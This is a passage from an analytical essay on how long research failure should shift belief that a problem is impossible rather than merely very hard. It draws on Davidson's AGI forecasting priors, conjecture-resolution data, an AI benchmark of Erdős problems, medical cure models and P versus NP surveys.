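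Laplace's rule does so badly here because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson points out that very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The 94% therefore comes from assuming an absurdly short timetable for AGI if it is possible, then counting the missed timetable as evidence that it is impossible, which makes the figure a poor guide to whether AGI is possible.

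Davidson took the size of these updates as a strong reason to prefer first-trial chances below 1/20 and a weak reason to prefer them below 1/100. This carries some risk, since anyone who picks a prior by the result it gives can reach whatever conclusion already seemed sensible. He has acknowledged that knowing about the failure may have influenced his preferred range, 1/1,000 to 1/100. But he also had other grounds for it. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had eventually reached, in a median time of 75 years, and adjusted for the list leaving out fields that failed.

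A safer remedy is to use several timetables and reweight them according to how well they fit the record. Suppose the 80% on "possible" is split equally between Laplace's rule and the version with a first-trial chance of 1/100. After 64 failures, the chance of impossibility is about 45%, compared with 94% from Laplace's rule alone. The failures count mainly against Laplace's rule, whose share of the belief in "possible" drops from 50% to 2.5%. Davidson applied the same method to three first-trial chances, 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, with equal starting weights. By 2020, their weights were about 7%, 36% and 56%.

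The effect also depends on how firmly someone holds her first estimate. Suppose again that the first-trial chance is 1/100 and 64 trials fail. If she is certain that 1/100 is right, the odds on impossibility rise by a factor of 1.9. With one virtual success and 99 virtual failures, they rise by a factor of 1.65. With a tenth of a virtual success and 9.9 virtual failures, which represents much weaker knowledge of the rate, they rise by a factor of only 1.2, because she attributes most of the failure to a low chance per trial. Davidson thought a prior this loose would suit only someone who knew in advance that the goal was either very easy or very hard. He preferred priors with between half and one virtual success.

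### What should count as one trial?

A calendar year is an odd unit for research, since a year with ten thousand people at work should count for more than a year with ten. Davidson preferred to count each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as one trial, rather than each calendar year or each researcher-year. After a thousand researcher-years, one trial takes ten more, and after a million it takes ten thousand more.

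He based this choice on a model of research by the economist Jones. If A is the level of a technology and L is the number of researchers, the model has

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ,

where δ is a constant. When φ is positive, earlier progress makes later research more productive, and when φ is negative, ideas get harder to find. Let R be the total researcher-years so far. Since L is the rate at which R grows, dA/dR = δ · A^φ. If φ is below 1, then once the starting level has become negligible, A grows in proportion to R^(1/(1 − φ)). Each 1% increase in total effort therefore raises the technology by the same percentage.

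The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that φ is below 1. Davidson supports this with the history of twentieth-century research, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. If φ had been 1 or more, that rate should have accelerated. The second is that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which Davidson calls a non-trivial claim. This assumption expresses his uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the effort required, which is also the reason for using a log-uniform prior.

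The rule of succession closely resembles the log-uniform prior but doesn't fully match it. Both measure effort by ratios, since every tenfold step contains 231 of the 1% trials, whether it runs from 1 to 10 researcher-years or from 1 million to 10 million. They differ in how they spread the probability over the steps. In the running example, the log-uniform prior gives each of the eight steps 12.5%, if the problem is solvable. The rule of succession with 1% trials and the same median gives the first step 20%, the fourth 7% and the eighth 3%, and leaves 33% for difficulties beyond the eighth.

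After each failure, therefore, the next step looks less promising under Davidson's rule and more promising under the log-uniform prior. The rise comes from the log-uniform prior's upper bound, which Davidson's framework does not allow for. He recommended a log-uniform prior to anyone confident that a known amount of effort would be enough.

Changing what counts as a trial can matter more than changing the formula. In the table above, the rule of succession raised the chance of unsolvability to 96% after a million failed researcher-years. If each trial is instead a 1% increase in total effort, the same rule with the same median gives 38%. The result differs so much because using equal percentages instead of equal amounts of effort changes how hard the person expects a solvable problem might be. Dividing a year into months makes almost no difference, as long as the chance of success on the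 first trial is scaled down to match.

For AGI, the new definition of a trial raised Davidson's central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, or about ten trials, compared with 4.3%, or about four trials, for American research as a whole. The higher rate increased both the number of past failures to account for and the number of future chances to succeed.

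He also tried something very close to the mixture prior, with computing power as the measure of effort. His range ran from 10²¹ arithmetic operations, his estimate of what a human brain performs in two weeks, to 10⁴¹, an estimate of what the nervous systems of all animals performed throughout evolution. He set aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than that and spread the rest evenly over the twenty tenfold steps, at 4% each. By his count, 2.7 steps had been tried without success by 2020, which raises the 20% to only 22%. As with fusion, the amount set aside covers both the chance that AGI is impossible and the chance that it is possible but needs a huge amount of computing power.

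### How long do conjectures take?

Historical records might show which of these priors is closest to the truth. Mathematical conjectures are convenient for this because historians can usually find the year someone stated a conjecture and the year someone settled it.

In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the ages at which mathematicians had solved 18 famous problems to forecast when P versus NP would be solved. That problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. They put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%. Readers of *New Scientist*, which published the forecast, objected that the list contained only solved problems. Such a list provides no evidence about unsolvability, since q is zero in it by construction.

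Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open problems too. From a list of conjectures on Wikipedia, they found usable dates for 144, of which mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012. They then simulated histories in which new conjectures appeared at a rate that grew by 2% a year, as in the real list, and each took a random time to settle. They dropped conjectures that were younger than 20 years or had been settled within 20 years, because many short-lived conjectures never become famous enough to be listed. They then looked for the distribution of settling times that best reproduced the real pattern.

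A constant chance of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, gave the best fit. But three other distributions fitted almost as well, and the differences weren't significant. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they couldn't identify the true distribution because they had too little data and the profession had changed too much.

One of the alternatives they fitted was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. For a conjecture that has been open for 100 years, the constant rate and the lognormal both multiply the odds on unsolvability by 2.7, which raises a 20% prior probability to 40%. At 500 years, the multiplier is 148 for the constant rate and about 21 for the lognormal, so the same prior rises to 97% or 84%. The two curves give similar results at ages where there are many conjectures to fit, but diverge for very old conjectures,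 where the choice of prior makes the most difference.

The same data can't show whether q is zero. Suppose every conjecture will eventually be settled, and mathematicians settle 1% of the open ones each year. They would settle 39% within 50 years and 63% within 100. If instead 20% will never be settled and mathematicians settle 1.35% of the other open ones each year, they would settle 39% within 50 years and 59% within 100. With only 50 conjectures followed for 100 years, chance alone would typically move the share settled by about seven percentage points, more than the four-point gap between the two cases. After 200 years the gap is 12 points, but few conjectures on the list are that old.

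For P versus NP, Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%. A constant 1% a year gives the same figure if the count starts in 1971, when the problem was posed. But they knew the problem was still open in 2012, and at a constant 1% its chance of being solved in the next twelve years was only 11%. They said they had also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, so the match may be a coincidence. The problem was still unsolved after 2024, which is weak evidence against a model that gave a solution a 41% chance.

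Davidson cites a lower rate from AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence for forecasting AI. Among notable conjectures that the group hadn't chosen for their difficulty, an open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. At that rate, a century of failure raises a 20% prior that a problem has no solution to 31%, compared with 40% at Hisano and Sornette's rate. Davidson considered these the best data for any of his comparison groups but the least relevant to AGI, since he doubted that building it was much like proving a theorem.

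### From a steady yearly rate to logarithmic returns

A constant yearly rate arguably supports something like the log-uniform prior rather than the constant-hazard prior, which long failure moves the most. If mathematicians settle a fixed share of open conjectures each year while their profession grows exponentially, each year's share takes more effort than the last. Equal chances of success then come from equal percentage increases in effort.

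The linear growth reported in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) would support the same conclusion for research in general. If knowledge grows by a fixed amount each year and the workforce by a fixed percentage, knowledge grows with the logarithm of effort. But steady growth across all of science doesn't show how difficulty varies from one problem to another. The paper's list of conjectures proved since 1960 includes the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78.

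Let r be the yearly chance that a conjecture is resolved and g the yearly growth rate of total effort. After t years, effort has grown by a factor of e^(gt), and the chance that the conjecture is still open is e^(−rt). Expressing that chance in terms of effort gives a Pareto prior with α = r/g. Hisano and Sornette's values of 1% for r and 2% for g give α = 1/2.

Failure raises the chance of unsolvability much faster under that prior than under the ones in the table. With α at one half, a conjecture still open at the start of a tenfold step has a 68% chance of being settled during it. Even AI Impacts' rate gives 49%. Both exceed the 30% limit in Cotton-Barratt's test for not knowing the order of magnitude. One failed tenfold step would raise the chance of unsolvability from 20% to 44% at Hisano and Sornette's rate and to 33% at AI Impacts', compared with 22% in the running example. If the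 argument is right, the records support measuring effort in tenfold steps, but they suggest that failure through a whole step is stronger evidence of unsolvability than a very wide log-uniform prior implies.

The growth rate is uncertain. Hisano and Sornette used world population growth as a stand-in for growth in the number of mathematicians, and thought it was probably too low. If the profession's total effort grew by 5% a year, α would be 0.2 and each tenfold step would have a 37% chance of success.

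A more serious difficulty is that the profession's total effort doesn't measure the effort spent on any one conjecture. The number of new conjectures also grew by about 2% a year, in step with population. If mathematicians divided their time evenly among a growing stock of problems, each problem would get about the same attention every year. The total effort spent on it would then grow linearly, and a constant yearly rate would mean a constant hazard. The same record can therefore support either the top row of the table or the bottom one. Deciding between them would require knowing the hours spent on each conjecture, but Hisano and Sornette had only dates.

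### Sixty-eight open problems

Experiments with AI systems can record the effort on each problem in dollars. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such conjectures, chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting from 652 that were still open in August 2026. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

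Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled five conjectures in all. Of the other 63, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 failed attempts.

Total spending on Astra rose roughly tenfold, from about $20,000 in the first run to over $220,000, while the number of solutions rose from two to five. These figures suggest slowly diminishing returns, but only weakly, because two points fit almost any rising curve. The extra attempts also varied in budget and set-up, and some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again.

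The repeats also show how much luck is involved. Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. It proved problem 571 once, for $617, and failed in two other attempts. A fixed difficulty D can't explain this variation, but Wu's model can, because it treats success as arriving at random. With this much luck involved, two failures by the same system may be only weak evidence about whether a problem is solvable.

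Later solutions confirmed this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI's running count for the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. Twelve of those solutions were new since the first report. Only seven of the 63 conjectures that Astra hadn't settled had fewer than two completed attempts, so at least five of the twelve new solutions were to conjectures among the 56 that had withstood all 172 attempts.

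Treating those failures as evidence of unsolvability requires an estimate of how often Astra settles a solvable problem of this kind. If the chance were one in three per attempt, three failures would multiply the odds that a problem is unsolvable by about 3.4. If it were one in a hundred, the multiplier would be only 1.03. The 172 failures don't show whether the conjectures were unsolvable or were solvable but mostly beyond Astra at that price.

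Some failures may have contained a solution. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money before translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, an 18-page AI solution to an Erdős problem outside the benchmark that needed 1.2 million lines in Lean. The formula for updating on failure depends on people recognising a solution when they have one, and here checking the solution could use up the budget.

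The selection of problems also limits what we can learn from the success rate, as it did with Arbesman and Courtland's list. Bloom's list contained only open problems, which excluded any that were easy enough to have been solved already, and he then picked the hardest-looking of those that remained. Two successes in 68 is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a newly posed problem will be solved for $300. The later count of 17 has a different limitation: it includes solutions from anyone, whatever they cost, so it can't be matched to a given amount of effort.

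The record sets only an upper limit on q. With 17 solved, at most 51 of the 68 problems, or 75%, can be unsolvable, down from 63, or 93%, in September. Further solutions will lower this limit, but further failures won't set a lower one, because a very hard but solvable problem would produce the same failures.

Even the ceiling depends on counting disproofs as successes, as in the Goldbach example. Two of Astra's five results were disproofs. One disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that some conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

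Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates the unsolvable share of a related set of problems, most of which ask for a particular mathematical object and can't be solved if no such object exists. Based on very rough guesses about each problem, it puts the share at very likely 10% or more and probably less than 40%. A failure that doubled the odds of unsolvability would turn 10% into 18% and 40% into 57%, so the starting guess would still matter more than the failure.

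## Can failure tell an impossible problem from a very hard one?

Failure alone can't show whether a problem has no solution or has one that requires more effort than anyone has made. Two researchers can disagree about whether a solution exists and still make the same predictions for as long as the work continues.

Suppose Ann holds the prior from the running example. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the problem is unsolvable, and she gives 10% to each of the eight tenfold steps from 1 to 100 million researcher-years. Ben is certain that a solution exists, but he thinks it could take up to 10 billion researcher-years. He gives 10% to each of the ten tenfold steps in his range.

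For any effort z up to 100 million, their chances of still having no solution are:

- Ann: 0.2 + 0.8 × (8 − log₁₀ z)/8 = 1 − (log₁₀ z)/10
- Ben: (10 − log₁₀ z)/10 = 1 − (log₁₀ z)/10

Because these are equal at every z, Ann and Ben also agree on the chance that the next year or the next tenfold step brings a solution. After four failed steps, for example, both give the next step a one-in-six chance of success. Someone who began undecided between their views would still be undecided after 100 million researcher-years of failure. A solution after 3,000 researcher-years wouldn't show whose prior was better either, because both gave that outcome the same chance.

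Ann's prior matches the original desk puzzle, and Ben's matches Falk and colleagues' version, which has two locked drawers. After 10,000 researcher-years of failed effort, the probability Ann gives to the problem being unsolvable has risen from 20% to 33%, and the probability Ben gives to it needing more than 100 million researcher-years has risen by the same amount.

A third researcher, Cara, gives 10% to the problem being impossible, 10% to a ninth tenfold step and 10% to each of the first eight. After seven failed steps, the eighth step, the ninth step and impossibility each have a probability of one third. Failure has more than tripled her probability that the problem is impossible, but it has done the same for the ninth step. The odds between those two will stay even until total effort passes 100 million researcher-years.

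Every mixture prior has a twin like Ben's, with no point mass and a longer range. If Ann's range runs from a to b, the twin's upper bound is

b* = a · (b/a)^(1/(1 − q)).

This means dividing the length of the range, measured in tenfold steps, by 1 − q. Eight steps become ten when q is 20% and sixteen when q is 50%. The extra stretch doesn't have to be log-uniform. Ben could spread his last 20% in any way beyond 100 million, and no failure before that point would be evidence for or against his choice.

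### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with cancer treatment. Some patients relapse and others never do, but a patient who is well today could belong to either group. Models that allow for a group who will never relapse are called *cure models*.

Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the idea to Boag in 1949. He had collected records from several English treatment centres and found that the survival times of patients who died of cancer roughly followed a lognormal curve. Where doctors had treated the disease early, he expected another large group to be alive and free of symptoms ten years later, and he proposed treating a proportion of patients as permanently cured. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, credit him and Berkson and Gage, who wrote in 1952, with introducing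 the standard formula:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) · S_u(t).

Here S(t) is the probability that a patient has not relapsed by time t, π is the proportion of patients cured, and S_u(t) is the probability that an uncured patient has not relapsed by then. The model has the same form as the mixture prior, with time in place of effort and relapse in place of a solution, so π corresponds to q and S_u(t) to ln(b/z)/ln(b/a). The probability that a patient who has not relapsed by time t is cured is π/S(t), which is the same formula as the one for updating on failed research.

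Boag applied his model to 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues estimate from his data that 30% were cured, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%. Deaths from the disease had almost stopped by 90 months after diagnosis, but one more woman died at about 121 months, so a doctor who pronounced everyone alive at 90 months cured would have been wrong.

### How long must doctors wait?

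If relapses stop and the survival curve levels off, the height of the plateau estimates π. The estimate is reliable only if doctors have followed patients past the latest time an uncured patient could relapse. Maller and Zhou formalized this condition in the 1990s as *sufficient follow-up*. When follow-up is too short, a patient who is still well may be cured or may relapse later, and the data can't be used to tell which.

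Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, show the effect with 261 leukaemia patients from one arm of a trial. They counted death, relapse, and finishing the initial treatment without remission as events. Over 7.3 years, 174 patients had an event, the last at 4.6 years, and the event-free survival curve then stayed flat at about 33%. The best-fitting mixture model estimated that 32% were cured. But when they cut off the same data at one year, the curve was still falling.

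According to the fitted model, a patient who had gone one year without an event had about a 62% chance of being cured, and one who had gone 7.3 years had a 99.6% chance. The 62% depends on what happened to the other patients later, so nobody could have worked it out from the first year's data alone.

A version of Maller and Zhou's test uses the quiet period between the last recorded event and the end of a study. If uncured patients were still having events when the study stopped, this period would probably be short. In the leukaemia trial it was 2.7 years, and 19 events had occurred in the 2.7 years up to and including the last event. The test's threshold was about 9.4 events, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues concluded that follow-up was sufficient.

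Data can pass this kind of test even when nobody is cured. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients who would all eventually have the event, but whose risk rose and fell in waves, coming close to zero around times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When they ended follow-up between times 2 and 3, they found a plateau at about 55%, and Maller and Zhou's tests indicated both a cured group and sufficient follow-up. When they extended follow-up to between times 6 and 7, the plateau fell to 25%, and the data passed both tests again.

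Putter and Andersen admit that their risk curve looks contrived, but point out that trials in which patients are examined only at fixed intervals also produce flat stretches. A list of mathematical conjectures could show a false plateau in the same way if each new technique led to a wave of solutions.

Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, argue that the original condition is too strict, because a very late relapse is almost always possible. They count follow-up as sufficient in practice if an uncured patient has less than a 1% chance of having the event after the study ends. They applied their test to 286 breast cancer patients, among whom the last death or distant spread of the cancer came at 80 months. Under the version that had worked best in their simulations, 150 months of follow-up counted as sufficient but 130 did not.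 That version therefore needed a period without events almost as long as the period in which they had occurred.

A second group of 1,233 patients failed the 1% standard even after almost 29 years, because deaths from breast cancer had continued until six months before the end of follow-up. The user of the test must also choose a time after which the event is practically impossible. Yuen and Musta tried 20 and 30 years for the smaller group and 30 and 40 for the larger. They say this choice should come from medical knowledge, so deciding whether doctors have waited long enough depends partly on information from outside the study.

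### One problem is one patient

A research funder has much less data than these statisticians. The leukaemia trial had 174 events to show how S_u(t) fell over time. A single unsolved problem is like a single patient who has not yet relapsed. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation, since it shows only that the event hasn't happened yet.

The whole record of failure then enters the calculation as one number, the probability of reaching effort z without a solution:

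q + (1 − q) · S_u(z).

This probability equals 1 if the problem is certainly impossible. It also comes arbitrarily close to 1 if the problem is certainly solvable but its difficulty lies far enough beyond z. So "impossible" and "enormously hard" tie as the explanations that best fit the record.

With many cases, knowing the shape of S_u can sometimes help before a plateau appears. For example, if uncured patients relapse at a constant rate, the survival curve bends as they relapse, and the bend gives information about how many of them there are. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish what a complete curve would determine from what the observed part can determine. For common shapes such as the lognormal, a complete curve would determine π.

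A complete curve would also distinguish Ann's prediction from Ben's, because the two diverge after 100 million researcher-years. Before that point, both predict the same straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its slope is (1 − q) divided by the number of tenfold steps in the solvable range, which is 0.1 for both Ann (0.8/8) and Ben (1/10). Many other pairs of q and range give the same slope. Even data from a thousand similar problems, each with its own log-uniform difficulty, wouldn't show which pair was right if work on all of them stopped before 100 million researcher-years.

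Differences between patients can provide another clue. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001), in *Identifiability of cure models*, showed that the parameters of the standard model are identified, meaning that different values imply different survival curves. The one exception is when patients' characteristics don't affect the timing of relapse among the uncured but can affect the chance of cure in any way. Hanin and Huang (2014), in *Identifiability of cure models revisited*, gave more general conditions for when the parameters can and can't be estimated. These results don't help with a single problem, because it offers no differences to compare.

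Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also warn that a cure model is better at describing the proportions in a population than at classifying individuals, but a funder with one problem needs to classify that problem.

### A deadline makes the two equivalent

Most people who fund research need the answer by some date. If a problem is too hard to solve before then, the result for them is the same as if it were impossible.

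Medicine already uses "cure" in this limited sense. Doctors have long considered advanced follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, incurable because patients relapse so late. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy* (Shadman, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2026) challenged this view with data from 531 trial patients followed for a median of 15.5 years. The disease progressed in 6.8% of patients a year during the first five years, but in only 0.6% a year between years 15 and 20. The paper's main model estimated that 42% of patients were cured (95% confidence interval 33% to 52%), and an alternative model estimated 48%.

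Shadman and colleagues consider a patient cured if the lymphoma has no chance of returning within the patient's expected lifespan, even if it would have returned later. Their estimate of the cure rate depends on doctors noticing relapses, but the trial required regular scans for only seven years. If doctors had missed half of the progressions after year ten, the estimated cure rate would fall to 34%.

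For research, let c be the total effort that people can spend before the deadline. The chance that the problem is *effectively* unsolvable, meaning that nobody can solve it in time, is

Q = q + (1 − q) · ln(b/c)/ln(b/a).

Suppose the ceiling c is one million researcher-years. Ann adds her 20% for impossibility to the 20% she gave the seventh and eighth steps, so her Q is 40%. Ben gave his last four steps a total of 40%, so his Q is also 40%. They can update on failure using the formula for unsolvability from the running example, with q replaced by Q and b by c.

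| Effort spent without success (researcher-years) | Ann's chance that no solution exists | Ann's and Ben's chance of no solution by 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 million | 50% | 100% |

In every row, Ben assigns zero probability to the problem having no solution. His disagreement with Ann about this doesn't affect the last column, which is the one that matters to someone who needs the answer in time.

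Real deadlines are often much tighter. Suppose a field has already spent 10,000 researcher-years on a problem and has 1,000 people working on it, with twenty years left. By the deadline, total effort will have tripled to 30,000 researcher-years, slightly less than half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. Ann and Ben both put the chance of success by then at 8%, so to them the problem is 92% likely to be effectively unsolvable. With 10,000 people working on it, the chance would be 22%.

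They agree because Ben's longer range exactly offsets his certainty that a solution exists. If Ann removed her 20% for impossibility and kept her range at eight steps, the chance of success with 1,000 people would rise from 8% to 12%. For a plan with a deadline, the total probability that a solution is out of reach matters, not how someone divides it between "never" and "too late".

### When the difference matters

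The difference matters if work may continue past the end of Ann's range. After 100 million failed researcher-years, she is certain that the problem is unsolvable, while Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that the next tenfold increase in total effort will solve it. In this example the disagreement is unlikely to matter in practice, because hardly any field will put in that much work.

With a shorter range, the two priors could start to disagree soon. Suppose someone gives 20% to impossibility and ends her range at 10,000 researcher-years. The matching prior without a point mass ends at 100,000, and a colleague who holds it would agree with her on every prediction up to 10,000. If the field reached that point without success, she would be certain that the problem was impossible, and her colleague would be certain that it would be solved by 100,000. Very few people would be that certain of either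 conclusion. Anyone whose prior leads to one of them should ask why they chose that upper bound.

The two possibilities can also call for different actions. If a problem is impossible, cheaper research won't solve it, but the people working on it can look for a way around it or choose a different goal. If it is only very hard, they might build better tools or wait until the work becomes cheaper. A large enough fall in the cost of research could even make Ben's ninth and tenth steps affordable.

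### What can separate them

Evidence other than the failures themselves can help distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. Sy and Taylor (2000) recommend the cure model when there is good scientific or empirical evidence that some subjects aren't susceptible to the event. Farewell (1986) had already asked, in the subtitle of *Mixture models in survival analysis*, whether such models were "worth the risk". Mudunkotuwa and colleagues start their procedure by asking clinical experts whether a cure is plausible, before looking at the survival curve.

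Prior knowledge can override even a very flat survival curve. Putter and Andersen note that if the event being studied includes death from any cause, true cure is impossible because everyone dies eventually. A plateau in the data, however long, would not be evidence that some patients will never die.

Research problems sometimes come with equally strong knowledge about their structure. Conservation of energy would rule out perpetual motion machines even if nobody had ever tried to build one. The question of whether White can force a win at chess is at the other extreme. Under rules that bring every game to an end, there are only finitely many possible games, so a complete search would settle the question. No computer could finish that search, but this shows only that the method takes too much computation. In the model, q is zero for chess.

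An *existence proof*, a demonstration that something can be done at all, also affects Ann and Ben differently, even when years of failure have left them with the same forecast. Suppose four tenfold steps have failed, and both give the next step a one-in-six chance. Then someone proves that a solution exists without finding it. Ann removes her point mass on impossibility, and her chance for the next step rises to one in four. Ben already believed in a solution, so his stays at one in six.

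Existence proofs often cover less than people want to know. The sun shows that fusion can release energy, but not that a reactor on Earth can generate electricity at a profit. A worked special case has similar limits. Mathematicians proved Fermat's last theorem for particular exponents long before anyone proved it for all of them. Those proofs showed that no obstacle blocked every case, but left open whether one argument could cover the infinitely many that remained.

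Weaker evidence can still move opinion much further than failure does. Suppose that after four failed steps someone finds an apparent obstacle to any solution, and that such a finding is ten times as likely if the problem is impossible as if it is solvable. Ann's probability of impossibility rises from 33% to 83%, and Cara's from 17% to 67%. Another failed tenfold step, taking 90,000 researcher-years, would have raised Ann's only to 40% and Cara's to 20%. Ben's would stay at zero in both cases because his prior rules out impossibility. He can learn from failure as well as Ann can, but not from an argument that the problem has no solution.

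## What if impossibility can be proved, or the question is ill-posed?

Sometimes researchers can prove that a problem has no solution, which ends the search. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The mixture prior doesn't allow for such proofs. Under it, the only possible discovery is a solution, so an unsolvable problem stays open forever.

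### Three ways for the work to end

Dividing the point mass q into two parts fixes this. A problem then belongs to one of three groups:

- it is solvable, and enough work will produce a solution;
- it is provably impossible, and enough work will produce a proof that no solution exists;
- it will never be resolved either way, for example because the question is ill-posed.

The last group also includes well-stated questions that the accepted axioms of mathematics can't settle.

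Statisticians call events *competing risks* when any of them can end an observation and the first to occur prevents the others. In a study of deaths from heart disease, for example, a patient may die in a car crash, and nobody will learn when her heart would have failed. Research on a problem can likewise end with a solution or a valid proof that there is none. But while the patient faces both risks, at most one of these endings is possible from the start, and the researchers don't know which.

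Let s, r and u be the probabilities of the three groups before any work. S is again the chance that a solvable problem would still be unsolved, and R is the chance that an impossible one would still have no proof of impossibility. A problem in the last group is certain to remain open. If neither a solution nor a proof has appeared, the three groups therefore have the weights

s · S, r · R and u,

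and dividing each weight by their total gives the new probabilities. The odds of solvable to provably impossible are now s · S : r · R. If solutions and impossibility proofs are equally hard to find when they exist, S equals R, and these odds stay at s : r however long the silence lasts. The first two weights shrink together while the third stays the same, so probability moves toward "never resolved".

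Suppose a problem starts with a 0.7 chance of being solvable, 0.2 of being provably impossible and 0.1 of being ill-posed. If a solution or an impossibility proof exists, the work needed to find it is equally likely to fall in any of eight tenfold steps from 1 to 100 million researcher-years, and each search receives the same amount of work. After four failed steps, S (the chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved) and R (the chance that a provably impossible one still has no proof) are both one half. This halves the first two weights to 0.35 and 0.1, while the ill-posed weight stays at 0.1. Dividing each by their total of 0.55 gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. After seven failed steps, the probabilities are 0.41, 0.12 and 0.47. At both points, the problem is still 3.5 times as likely to be solvable as provably impossible.

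With q at 30%, the earlier formula gives a 46% chance that there is no solution after four failed steps, compared with 36% here. The figure here is lower because it takes into account that nobody has proved the problem impossible. If it were impossible, someone might well have proved it by now, so the lack of a proof is evidence in favour of a solution.

The ill-posed share grows this quickly only if nobody would ever notice the defect. Sometimes people do notice, as Bertrand did with his questions about random geometric objects. If researchers would find the defect in half of the ill-posed cases, on the same log-uniform schedule, the three probabilities after four failed steps would be 0.67, 0.19 and 0.14.

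### When one search gets most of the work

In many fields, nearly everyone looks for a solution rather than trying to prove that there is none. The table starts from the same 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and shows the position after 10,000 researcher-years of failed attempts at a solution.

| Researcher-years spent on impossibility proofs | Solvable | Provably impossible | Ill-posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
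| 100 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| 1 or less | 54% | 31% | 15% |

In the last row, nobody has seriously looked for an impossibility proof, so the lack of one doesn't change the chance of a solution. It stays at the 54% given by the earlier formula.

In the middle row, the search for proofs has had only 1% of the work that went into solutions, but it has still covered two of its eight steps because each step is a factor of ten. The same row applies if both searches get 10,000 researcher-years and impossibility proofs are 100 times harder, with a range from 100 to 10 billion researcher-years. If they are 10,000 times harder, the last row applies. In each case, finding neither a solution nor a proof raises the relative odds of whichever would have taken longer to find. If impossibility proofs were easier to find than solutions, a long search without either would make a solution more likely relative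 to provable impossibility.

### Fifty years of P versus NP

Since the question was posed in 1971, no one has proved either that P equals NP or that they differ. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One NP problem, SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would provide one for every other problem in NP.

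A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore prove that P = NP, and a proof that none exists would show that P ≠ NP. People have worked hard at both. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), Cook never had any good ideas for solving P versus NP, and the MIT computer scientist Michael Sipser thinks he has spent as much as a decade on it.

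Many proofs have been claimed for P versus NP, but none has won acceptance. Gerhard Woeginger's list of supposed proofs had 116 entries in September 2016. Lipton (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, counts 62 for "equal", 49 for "not equal", 3 for unprovable or undecidable, and 2 oddities.

The question of whether P = NP is precise, so it is unlikely to be ill-posed. The third group consists mainly of the possibility that the usual axioms can't settle it. A proof that P = NP might not fit neatly into any of the groups. The computer scientist Donald Knuth points out that P = NP requires only that a fast algorithm exists, and mathematicians could prove that without finding one. They already know that fast algorithms exist for a large family of questions about graphs, but have the algorithm for only a few of them. Such a proof would answer the mathematical question but leave someone who wants to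 solve SAT quickly without a way to do it.

### What the experts believe

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has surveyed theorists three times on whether they think P equals NP. For the first survey, he posted to newsgroups and emailed people he knew (Gasarch, 2002). He repeated it in 2012 (Gasarch, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*) and in 2019 (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*), which appears to be the latest survey of its kind.

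| Published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Independent of the axioms | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 3% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 88% |

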